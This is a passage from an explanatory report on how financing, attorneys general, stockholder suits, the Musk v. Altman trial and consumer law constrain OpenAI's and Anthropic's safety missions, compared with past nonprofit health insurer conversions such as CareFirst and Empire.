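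| OpenAI's investors | They could reclaim or withhold money. | They set deadlines, and OpenAI restructured in time. |
| Google, at Anthropic | It can defer financing if revenue misses a target. | None known |
| Amazon, at Anthropic | It provides further money only as capacity milestones are met. | None known |
| Broadcom, at Anthropic | It can charge more interest on loans made during a breach. | None known |
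| SpaceXAI, at Anthropic | It can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027. | None known |

The lack of known cases at Anthropic is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic's revenue has historically exceeded Google's targets, so Google has had no missed targets to defer money over. Managers may also consider how a supplier would probably react before anyone complains, and outsiders would not see this.

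### Whether revenue pays for safety

Both companies can argue that commercial success serves the mission because it keeps them at the frontier. Sutskever said in court, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." Companies that build the most capable models can also give researchers the access they need to study them.

Campbell disagreed with part of this. She accepted that OpenAI needed huge computing power for its commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A smaller laboratory could study safety methods, test other companies' models or advise governments. But it would have less influence over the leading companies and might have to ask them for access.

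The argument is a sound reason to earn money, but it does not establish how much is enough. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly when it dissolved its superalignment team, so growth alone did not protect that research. The argument would be stronger if a company committed a fixed share of its revenue or computing power to safety and let outsiders check the figures.

A company also takes on new obligations when it uses its expected revenue growth to justify larger contracts. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up the development of better AI. If so, Anthropic can stay at the frontier only by pursuing one of the capabilities that its safety researchers have most reason to worry about.

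### When a board could afford to say no

A board that wants to delay a model first needs enough cash to cover the delay without asking investors for more. Anthropic had about $131 billion before its listing and raised roughly $117 billion after costs, for a total of about $248 billion. If it held back a model for six months and lost a fifth of its revenue as a result, the delay would cost about $6.7 billion at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, less than 3 per cent of that cash. Even if Google also deferred its remaining $10 billion, Anthropic could pay its bills for the coming year.

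Slowing down for several years would be much harder. If the $451.6 billion expected by the end of 2030 includes the $70.7 billion due in the first year, the rest averages about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would total $67 billion over a full year at the same rate. Dario Amodei has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the worst tenth of outcomes, so that it can still meet its obligations. But it may not be able to meet them if it deliberately stops growing.

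The financing terms should also leave room for a safety delay. For example, a contract could suspend revenue targets while a company fixes a dangerous model, and computing agreements could let it resell capacity it does not need. Investors might charge for such terms, but companies in Anthropic's position can probably get them, because a company that investors are eager to fund has some power to set conditions. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading AI companies' computing growth.

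The board must keep enough of the staff, too. It would have a better chance of this if it could explain the danger with evidence, had a capable successor ready in case the chief executive resigned, and did not act just before employees expected to sell their shares. It also needs its own sources of information. The directors in 2023 distrusted what Altman told them but had to rely on a few senior managers to find out more, and could not count on those managers to support them publicly afterwards.

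Finally, a board's power depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's board could refuse to release one dangerous model, and the company could bear the losses. To hold back such models for years, the board would probably need Anthropic's main competitors to accept the same limits, through an agreement or a law.

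## Who can enforce a mission commitment

Directors who neglect a mission have little to fear unless someone can sue them or punish them in another way. Anyone who sues needs standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) and enough information to prove the claim. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are in the best position to enforce OpenAI's mission. Anthropic is not a charity, so no official supervises its mission in the same way. Enforcement there depends mostly on stockholders and on laws that apply to every large AI company.

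### Attorneys general

Because a charity has no owners, the attorney general supervises it. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. This authority covers OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation, because it extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half before he accepted the restructuring, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

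The memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI gives him several ways to keep watching it.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. | No due date or required contents |
| 18 | Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter or more often. | Nothing obliges either side to tell the public what they discussed. |
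| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of the company's mission, weaker rights for OpenAI Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. | The attorney general gets a warning but no veto. |
| 20 | The Foundation pays the reasonable cost of experts who help the attorney general review those changes. | It covers only the changes in paragraph 19. |
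| 24 | The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes. | No set penalty for a breach |

A notice that leaves out important facts does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot start the 21 days with a vague letter. OpenAI also cannot end the memorandum on its own, because that takes the written consent of both sides, but a later attorney general could agree to release the company.

The consequences of a breach are less clear. The attorney general would have to ask a judge for an order. Only he and the Foundation are parties to the memorandum, so if the company's managers broke one of the memorandum's promises, he would probably have to bring the case against the Foundation for failing to use its control over them.

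He might also try to reopen the restructuring. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI hid something important, he could argue that his agreement no longer held. But investors have since put $122 billion into the new company, and a judge would hesitate to undo a transaction that so many people had relied on.

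According to the two sides' memorandum, OpenAI also brings California thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion in economic benefit each year, so an elected official has some reason not to drive the company away. Even so, pressure from Bonta and his Delaware counterpart made OpenAI drop its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

### Stockholders and section 367

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can sue its directors for breaching their balancing duty. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, a holding worth $2 million is also enough.

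A stock market listing greatly lowers the stake that stockholders need to sue companies this valuable. OpenAI PBC has not listed its shares, so at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, plaintiffs would need a stake worth about $17 billion. Anthropic is listed, so its stockholders need only $2 million in shares, which was about 24,100 shares at the listing price of $83. A pension fund or a few former employees could easily own that much.

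No stockholder is known to have won such a case. Courts defer heavily to a PBC's directors. Under section 365, a failure to balance also does not normally count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest, so a company's charter can protect its directors from paying damages. A stockholder could still ask for a court order, but would have to pay lawyers for a result that mainly benefits other people.

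Stockholders who want more profit can also use Section 367. An investor in Anthropic could claim that its directors had delayed a model without considering stockholders' interests at all. The same deferential test would apply, so the suit would probably fail if the board's records showed that the directors had considered those interests.

Much smaller stockholders might be able to enforce OpenAI PBC's mission-only clause. Section 367's ownership threshold limits suits over the duty to balance, and the clause replaces balancing with a different rule on safety and security. A stockholder with a few shares could therefore argue that the threshold does not apply, though no court appears to have considered this argument.

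### Why donors and the public usually cannot sue

Donors generally give up control of the money they give to a charity. Under the traditional rule, the attorney general can sue if the charity misuses a gift, but the donor cannot. If donors could sue, a charity with thousands of them might have to spend donations defending itself against any who disliked its decisions. The main exception is for a donor who attached conditions to the gift or kept some legal interest in the property. California also lets the directors and officers of its own charities sue, as well as private people whom the attorney general authorises.

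Members of the public are in an even weaker position to enforce the mission, because courts generally require plaintiffs to show an injury of their own. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit all of humanity, so if it neglected its mission, no individual would have a claim that everyone else did not share. Someone directly harmed by an AI model could sue over that harm, but the court would not need to consider whether the company had served its mission.

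These rules leave much to the attorney general's judgment. If the attorney general decides not to act, a donor has to find an exception to the rules, and an ordinary member of the public has almost no way to change that decision.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk came closer than anyone else to testing whether OpenAI's original mission could be enforced in court. He had helped found the nonprofit, donated about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in California state court in February 2024, then in federal court that August, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. California's attorney general declined to join the case.

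Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers spent more than a year narrowing Musk's suit against OpenAI. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* reported that she let a claim of unjust enrichment go forward. In August 2025 she dismissed two racketeering claims and allowed OpenAI to countersue over what it called harassment and a "sham bid" to buy the company, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

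In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to end Musk's case without a trial. It argued that he had never expected to be paid for his contributions, had not justifiably relied on the promises he alleged, and had sued too late. The judge refused in January 2026. She found the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. But Musk said he had given his money for a specific charitable purpose, on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. If that was true, he was more than an ordinary donor.

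Elon Musk took two claims against OpenAI and its leaders to trial: breach of charitable trust, which means diverting property from the charitable purpose for which it was given, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its investment. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the court first had to decide whether Altman's and Brockman's early communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, and then whether they had violated it.

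Musk wanted the defendants to give up as much as $150 billion for charitable use. He also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and undo the for-profit structure. The Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reported that Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into liability and remedies phases and gave the jury only an advisory role. She would make the final decision.

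Testimony began in Oakland on 28 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. He confronted Brockman with an old journal entry saying it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI and stopped funding it when they refused. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI. OpenAI also denied promising to stay a nonprofit forever, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

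The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his August 2024 filing could reach back only to August 2021. OpenAI argued that he had missed the deadline because his direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit company was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said this deal had removed the caps on investors' profits, although OpenAI did not formally replace them until 2025.

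On Monday 18 May, the nine jurors sided with OpenAI after less than two hours. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. When the verdict came in, the judge was already hearing a witness on remedies, who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. The judge adopted the verdict as her own, citing "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

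The jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" because it meant that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Molo objected that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Savitt's point is a fair criticism of Musk, but Molo is right that a verdict about timing does not settle whether OpenAI breached its commitment to its mission.

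Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). There was no sign of a ruling by early December 2026. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings. If Musk won, the court would probably order further proceedings on the alleged breach before anyone had to pay.

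The verdict also showed a wider problem for private enforcers: time limits suit a single broken promise better than a gradual change over many years, like OpenAI's. In 2019 the nonprofit still controlled the new company and profits were capped, so a donor who sued then would have had trouble proving harm. But a donor who waited until the harm was obvious risked missing the deadline. Time limits still have a good purpose, because a charity should not have to defend old decisions indefinitely.

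California's attorney general has ten years to bring a comparable claim, and Musk's delay would not count against that claim. The attorney general's agreement not to object to the restructuring would be a bigger obstacle.

Musk lost, but his lawsuit forced OpenAI to disclose far more than it had volunteered. The trial produced Zico Kolter's account of the two delays that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) requested, and the list of Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. Attorneys general and stockholders can now use that evidence. It would be unwise to rely on another such case, because few donors could pay for one or would have a competitor's reasons to bring it.

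### How well OpenAI has kept the restructuring agreements

Nobody outside the offices of the attorneys general can fully check whether OpenAI has kept its promises of October 2025. The most careful public attempt is Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment. In it, Tyler Whitmer and four colleagues at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, graded 20 commitments.

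| Grade | Commitments | Evidence and later events |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | California headquarters; OpenAI Class N control; same mission for both organisations; publishing the Charter; the SSC's power to halt releases | Public documents and Kolter's testimony support these grades. |
| Presumed compliant (8) | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets in California; the Foundation's six approval rights; the SSC's status; its chair's access to company meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; directors' training | The critics found no public sign of a breach. |
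| Partially compliant (1) | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | OpenAI has added parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Florida's attorney general and others say its protections are inadequate. |
| Uncertain (1) | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees | OpenAI had not published the details. |
| Potentially noncompliant (3) | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors | The critics cited the Hugging Face incident, the lack of oversight staff and directors' business ties. |
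| To be determined (2) | A second director who sits only on the Foundation's board; the annual report | Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September. |

The eight presumptions are the most revealing part of the assessment. For example, the critics assumed that OpenAI was meeting the attorneys general regularly, but neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general have said how often they meet or what they discuss. The attorneys general could answer many of these questions with a short public statement. They may prefer private meetings because managers speak more openly there, but outsiders then have to trust both the company and the attorneys general.

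None of the three "potentially noncompliant" grades proves a breach. The evidence on resources is probably the strongest. OpenAI could easily rebut it by naming the people who help the SSC, but would struggle to prove what directors had in mind when they made a decision.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared in late October, was harsher. It found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on control of the company "but not the intent". It also criticised OpenAI for removing safety from the mission statement, while Not For Private Gain graded the company compliant on its mission. Not For Private Gain has the better reading of the agreement, since OpenAI changed a tax filing and not the certificate of incorporation. A letter sent to Bonta in May by the same authors had also objected that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". Bonta had accepted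 almost complete overlap between the boards when he signed the memorandum, so the letter was as much a complaint about the agreement as about OpenAI's conduct.

OpenAI has mostly answered these critics through separate announcements, such as Christiano's appointment and the safeguards it promised after the Hugging Face incident. These announcements do not resolve their central complaint, because OpenAI has not published the documents others need to check its compliance.

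The first annual report on the mission should supply some of that information. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, and no report had been found by early December 2026. OpenAI can argue that the report is not yet late, since paragraph 17 sets no date and companies often report on a year some months after it ends, but that argument weakens as time passes.

Delaware law normally requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement on its public benefit only every two years. OpenAI promised to report publicly every year. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to include figures for the SSC's money, staff and access to technology, so that readers can compare one year with the next, and an account of when managers told the committee about safety incidents. Paragraph 17 doesn't require this level of detail, and OpenAI could satisfy its wording with a much more flattering report.

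### Enforcement that does not depend on a mission

SB 53, California's AI safety law, applies to large AI developers whatever their legal form. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they do not, the attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general has to show only that the company departed from its written policy, not that its directors put profit first.

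That is easier to prove than a breach of a mission, but the penalty is small. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Several violations could cost more, and a public finding would embarrass a company that markets itself as careful. Because developers write the frameworks the law depends on, a company can lower its legal risk by promising less.

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied violating the law. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI urged California's governor to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits. The *OpenAI Report Card* noted that the company's own reforms remained voluntary in the meantime.

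California's attorney general is also investigating the Hugging Face incident. His investigation may be the best chance to learn whether OpenAI's managers kept the SSC informed, because he can demand internal documents and already supervises the nonprofit that the committee belongs to. He could use what he finds to enforce state law against the company or to press the Foundation about its oversight.

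The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is conducting a broader investigation. On 14 October 2026 it served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, for documents about their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The demands are not findings of wrongdoing. But federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company could break the law by making a false public statement about safety, even if its directors had no legal duty to put safety first. For Anthropic, the FTC may be a more serious enforcer than any stockholder, since it does not need to own shares or prove that the board failed to balance profit and mission.

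States can use their own consumer laws in the same way. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over alleged deceptive practices and harm to people in the state.

Private groups have also tried to use consumer law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

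Standing will probably be an early obstacle here too. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time and resources to counter the practice, which gives the nonprofits a plausible argument. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt the work of five companies over harm that has mostly not happened yet, and the judge may well think legislators should make that decision.

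Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

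## Charities that became for-profit companies

State officials had long experience with nonprofit conversions before OpenAI proposed one. American health insurers and hospitals had been converting from nonprofits to for-profit companies since the 1980s. *In This Issue* (Gray, 2003) reports that Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, which began as nonprofit insurers, had converted in more than a dozen states by late 2003. Maryland and Kansas had refused conversions, and a plan in North Carolina had withdrawn its proposal.

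The officials who reviewed these conversions mostly tried to keep the charities' wealth for the public, so some foundations received billions of dollars. The officials seldom kept any say over how the converted companies behaved, which matters most for a safety mission.

### The usual bargain

If a nonprofit insurer could sell itself for less than it was worth, the buyers would keep value that belonged to its charitable purpose and came partly from decades of tax exemptions. States therefore settled on an exchange in which a foundation, usually a new one, receives the full market value of the business, as estimated by valuers, in cash or shares. The foundation spends this on something close to the charity's old purpose. The company then has no further charitable obligations and can set prices, drop unprofitable products and pay dividends like any competitor.

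Maryland wrote detailed conditions for this exchange into law, which the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) set out when it reviewed a large conversion. The state's insurance commissioner may approve a conversion only if proper steps ensure that:

- the value of the charity's assets is safe;
- their fair value goes to a public health foundation;
- no part of them reaches the charity's officers or directors;
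- those people receive nothing from the deal except pay for continuing to work at the new company.

All four conditions concern money. The commissioner must also consider whether people would lose access to health care, but the law does not make such a loss an automatic bar.

### California learns to ask for the full price

Some early buyers in California made large gains. Health Net, a nonprofit health plan with 800,000 members, converted to a for-profit company in 1991. The investment bank Salomon Brothers valued it at between $250 million and $300 million, and outsiders offered from $130 million to $300 million. The board accepted $127 million from a group of insiders that included its chairman. By the bank's valuation, they underpaid by at least $123 million. The Maryland Insurance Administration later cited the sale as an outrageous example of self-enrichment.

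Blue Cross of California nearly became a for-profit company without paying anything to charity. In 1993 it raised $517 million by selling shares in a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, according to an encyclopedia entry, *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. The nonprofit parent had not converted, and state regulators approved the arrangement without requiring a charitable payment. A year later, the state's Department of Corporations decided that the arrangement had failed to protect the charity's assets, according to Consumer Reports (2013).

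Blue Cross then offered $100 million. Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, refused because the sum was far below the value the company had built up as a charity, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. He required Blue Cross to dedicate its entire 80 per cent stake in WellPoint to charity. The two companies announced a plan to do so in February 1996, and the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) valued it at about $3 billion. Consumer Reports puts the final amount at more than $3.2 billion, which is more than 32 times the first offer.

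The money went to two new foundations. The California Endowment received $900 million at first and the California HealthCare Foundation $2.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Accounts differ on the totals, probably because part of the payment was in shares. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) describes how the state also hired its own consultants to value the company and advise on running the foundations, and how a group of executive search firms helped find directors for the Endowment. This protection of the assets has lasted, and the California Endowment still has more than $3 billion.

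But the foundations could not make WellPoint behave like a nonprofit. Leonard Schaeffer, its chief executive, later told a hearing in Maryland that it was "unethical" to use the profits from one insurance product to make another cheaper. He thought every product should pay for itself. The heads of nonprofit Blue Cross plans in Pennsylvania told the same inquiry that they subsidised some products to keep them affordable. In California, a foundation could fund a clinic that treated uninsured people, but this would not lower WellPoint's premiums.

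### Maryland refuses CareFirst

WellPoint went on to buy Blue Cross plans in other states. In January 2002 it applied to buy CareFirst, the nonprofit that owned the plans in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia, for $1.3 billion, and it later raised its offer to $1.37 billion in cash. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal in March 2003, after his staff had reviewed 85,000 pages of documents and 100 hours of testimony.

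Larsen's advisers at the Blackstone Group, an investment firm, put CareFirst's fair value at $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion, so the offer was $80 million to $280 million short. Larsen treated that range as a minimum because he thought CareFirst had run a poor auction. CareFirst had two bidders, WellPoint and another insurer called Trigon, but no valuation of its own to judge their bids by. It told Trigon that seats on the merged company's board were important, so Trigon offered more seats instead of more money. WellPoint's first bid was lower than Trigon's. CareFirst encouraged WellPoint to match Trigon's price and apparently asked for no more after that.

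The board relied on Credit Suisse First Boston, the bank that had negotiated the sale, to tell it whether the price was fair. The bank stood to earn $13 million if the sale went through and about $750,000 if it did not.

CareFirst's managers spent months negotiating their own payouts. The original terms gave executives $68 million. WellPoint acknowledged that it would have been willing to pay this sum for the company, so the payouts would have come at the foundation's expense. A Trigon manager testified that he had called the bonuses "greedy, stupid and illegal", though a CareFirst executive disputed that he had used such strong language. The companies eventually dropped some of the payments and raised the price by the same amount. They kept bonuses for executives who stayed on after the merger, and Larsen ruled that these still broke the law.

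These findings would have been enough to stop the sale, but Larsen also examined whether CareFirst's board had considered the company's mission. The Maryland plan's founding document required it to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense". Larsen found that the directors had hardly discussed how giving up nonprofit status would affect that purpose, and he considered this failure alone sufficient reason to reject the sale.

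The Abell Foundation's *Blue Cross Conversion* found that CareFirst had been gradually backing away from its traditional role in Maryland while it was still a nonprofit. It had withdrawn its FreeState health plan and required the plan's members to undergo medical screening for new cover, which pushed several thousand of them into the state's programme for high-risk patients. Nonprofit status had kept investors out, but it had not made managers put affordable insurance first.

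CareFirst mainly argued that it needed to convert to raise enough money to compete with national insurers. Larsen rejected this argument too. CareFirst had almost three times the market share of its nearest competitor in Maryland, and its own experts had concluded that it could pay for everything it needed except large acquisitions.

Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) described the refusal as an important precedent for other states. Maryland's legislature then went further, barring CareFirst from converting for five years, replacing its board and creating an oversight committee, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003). The new law gave CareFirst an explicit mission that included supporting health care for people without insurance. It also limited directors' pay and set up a nine-member committee to nominate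 new directors for Maryland's seats (D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking, 2003). The governor and the leaders of the legislature would appoint the committee.

In October 2003, the District of Columbia's insurance commissioner ordered CareFirst to ignore the Maryland law because he thought the District should control its own plan. But Maryland was still using the law five years later. CareFirst had dismissed William Jews, its chief executive during the failed sale, and proposed to pay him nearly $18 million. Maryland's insurance commissioner cut the payment by half, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Insurance Commissioner Reduces Termination Payment to Former CareFirst CEO by 50%* (2008).

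### New York takes most of Empire's proceeds

Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield in New York had a stronger financial case for converting. It had long accepted every applicant and charged everyone in an area the same premium, whatever their health. Commercial insurers attracted its healthier customers with lower prices. Between 1986 and 1995, Empire lost about $800 million and half its subscribers, according to Judge Read in *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. State* (2005).

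Empire first proposed the usual arrangement, in which all of its value would go to a new charitable foundation. The state's insurance superintendent approved the plan in 1999. Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, objected that state law did not allow an insurer like Empire to convert.

In January 2002 the legislature changed the law to redirect 95 per cent of Empire's value to a public fund, leaving only 5 per cent for a charity. The state would use the fund for health programmes and to help employers recruit and keep health workers. The law declared that this spending was consistent with Empire's original purpose, and it protected Empire's directors from liability for taking part. New York received $4.6 billion between the fiscal years 2006 and 2010, according to the Citizens Budget Commission's *Three Strikes Against the Governor's Proposed Conversion Revenue*. Robinson (2003),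 in *The Curious Conversion of Empire Blue Cross*, wrote that the state used Empire's assets partly to "repay political obligations".

Empire subscribers and advocacy groups sued to stop the conversion or have all the proceeds sent to a foundation. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed their claims in June 2005. Judge Read reasoned that Empire had chosen to convert, and that it had always served to finance hospitals as well as to help patients. She also held that a nonprofit's certificate of incorporation is not a contract with the public. On that view, a mission in a founding document binds the organisation, but the people it is supposed to benefit cannot sue for breach of contract if the organisation abandons it.

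The court gave the subscribers standing because nobody else could protect Empire's charitable assets. The attorney general had to defend the new law, and the directors were immune. This was a rare exception to the rule that leaves such cases to the attorney general, and the subscribers still lost.

Horwitz and Fremont-Smith (2005), in *The Common Law Power of the Legislature*, argued that the legislature had no power to direct the money. They cited several centuries of common law against it and criticised the attorney general for defending the state instead of the public's interest in a charity. Their worry about the state's motives was reasonable. The New York State Assembly's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2005) shows that the governor proposed that year to let any nonprofit health plan convert on Empire's terms, and that his financial plan already counted on $400 million from the next conversion.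 A government that has already budgeted the proceeds is not a neutral judge of whether a charity should convert. The state never received the $400 million, because the insurer it was counting on merged with another and later dropped its plan to convert.

### What happened to patients and premiums

Researchers have compared converted hospitals and insurers with similar ones that did not convert. In the largest recent hospital study, published in the medical journal JAMA, Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) followed 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 and 631 matched hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. Death rates among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, did not rise relative to the comparison group, and the converted hospitals did not start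 treating a noticeably smaller share of poor or minority patients.

An older study was less reassuring. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?*, found that patients' death rates rose in the first one to two years after a conversion, while staffing fell and profits increased sharply. The harm was much smaller after that. The researchers had expected new owners to save money on aspects of quality that patients cannot easily observe. By the period the newer study covered, hospitals had to publish more information about their quality, which may have made such savings harder to hide.

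For insurers, market power seems to matter most. *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Dafny, 2019) examines Blue Cross conversions in 11 states. Where the converting plan had a large market share, both it and its competitors raised premiums. More people also enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, perhaps because they could no longer afford private insurance. CareFirst was dominant in Maryland, so these results would predict higher premiums if it converted.

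The hospital results suggest that a charity can become a for-profit company without its everyday work getting much worse. But hospitals have licences, inspectors and established standards of care that stay in place when the owner changes. AI companies have far fewer such outside controls, so more depends on the people who run them.

The studies also measure common outcomes, such as deaths and premiums, and would probably miss a rare disaster. If conversion gave each hospital an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe each year, the 237 hospitals together would have about one extra catastrophe every four years, too few for a statistical study to link to the conversions. People worry most about AI failures of this rare, very serious kind.

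### Why money cannot replace control over safety

Health regulators could accept money in place of a nonprofit insurer's mission because money can buy some of what the insurer provides. Maryland's consultants estimated that a foundation with $1 billion could spend about $40 million a year. With matching federal funds, that would have paid for 17,000 to 32,000 more adults to be on Medicaid.

Even in health care, the exchange is imperfect. One of the consultants said a foundation's grants can be a "drop in the bucket" compared with a state's total health spending. Larsen also feared that a converted CareFirst would drop more of its unprofitable customers. The foundation might then spend its money insuring people who had lost coverage because of the sale, leaving Maryland no better off.

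A safety mission depends much more on timing. If an AI company released a model that helped someone start an epidemic, a rich foundation could pay for vaccines and hospital beds, but it could not bring back the dead. It would need the power to stop the release, which grant money does not give it. A foundation could still do useful work by funding safety research or defences against misuse, provided that the company acted on the research and the defences were ready in time.

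OpenAI's first plan resembled the usual deal when health charities became for-profit companies, because it would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The 2025 restructuring kept only part of that deal.

| | Usual health conversion | OpenAI's restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| What does the charity receive? | The full value of the business | A 26 per cent stake and a warrant for more shares |
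| What does it do afterwards? | It makes grants. | It makes grants and supervises the company. |
| Who chooses the company's directors? | Stockholders or the new owner | The OpenAI Foundation |
| What does the company owe the mission? | Nothing | It must put the mission first on safety and security, and weigh it in other decisions. |

OpenAI's restructuring therefore preserved more control over the company's conduct than the conversions in California and New York did. OpenAI also had a stronger case for needing capital than CareFirst, because it was competing to build data centres that no charity could afford.

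It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's nonprofit got a fair price. The public had a claim to all of CareFirst's value, but OpenAI's investors already had claims to its profits up to certain caps, and the nonprofit was giving up a right to profits above them. Even an established insurer was difficult to value. Blackstone's first estimates for CareFirst ranged from $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion, and it lowered its valuation within six months, partly because similar companies' share prices had fallen. Estimates of what OpenAI might earn in an extreme success would differ far more. Larsen published his reasoning and his adviser's figures, so outsiders could check them. The restructuring agreements list OpenAI's commitments but contain no comparable analysis of what the nonprofit gave up.

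OpenAI could argue that the nonprofit deserved less money because it kept control, which buyers pay for. In one of its calculations for CareFirst, Blackstone added 20 to 30 per cent to the value of comparable shares because WellPoint would control the whole company. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the same premium would be $170 billion to $256 billion. This is a crude guide to what investors might pay for the Foundation to give up its Class N stock in OpenAI, since a buyer may also pay extra for savings it expects from a merger. Such a deal would complete the kind of exchange that the attorneys general prevented in 2025.

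The argument also depends on the Foundation using its control. CareFirst's directors had full legal authority to keep insurance affordable, but they let managers pursue profit targets instead. Maryland responded by having public officials choose the people who would nominate new directors. The selection of the California Endowment's board was extremely thorough. The attorneys general asked for much less separation at OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also run the company they are supposed to restrain.

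## Companies where a foundation or special board protects a mission

When nonprofit health insurers became ordinary companies, the public usually kept the money but lost its say over the business. At Novo Nordisk, Hershey, Mozilla and Ben & Jerry's, founders or sellers tried to give a body other than the ordinary investors a lasting say in the business. Novo Nordisk, Hershey and Mozilla each have a foundation or trust with enough votes to replace the company's directors. Ben & Jerry's special board depended on a contract with the company's only shareholder, and by January 2026 the board had no independent members left.

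### Novo Nordisk's foundation changes the board

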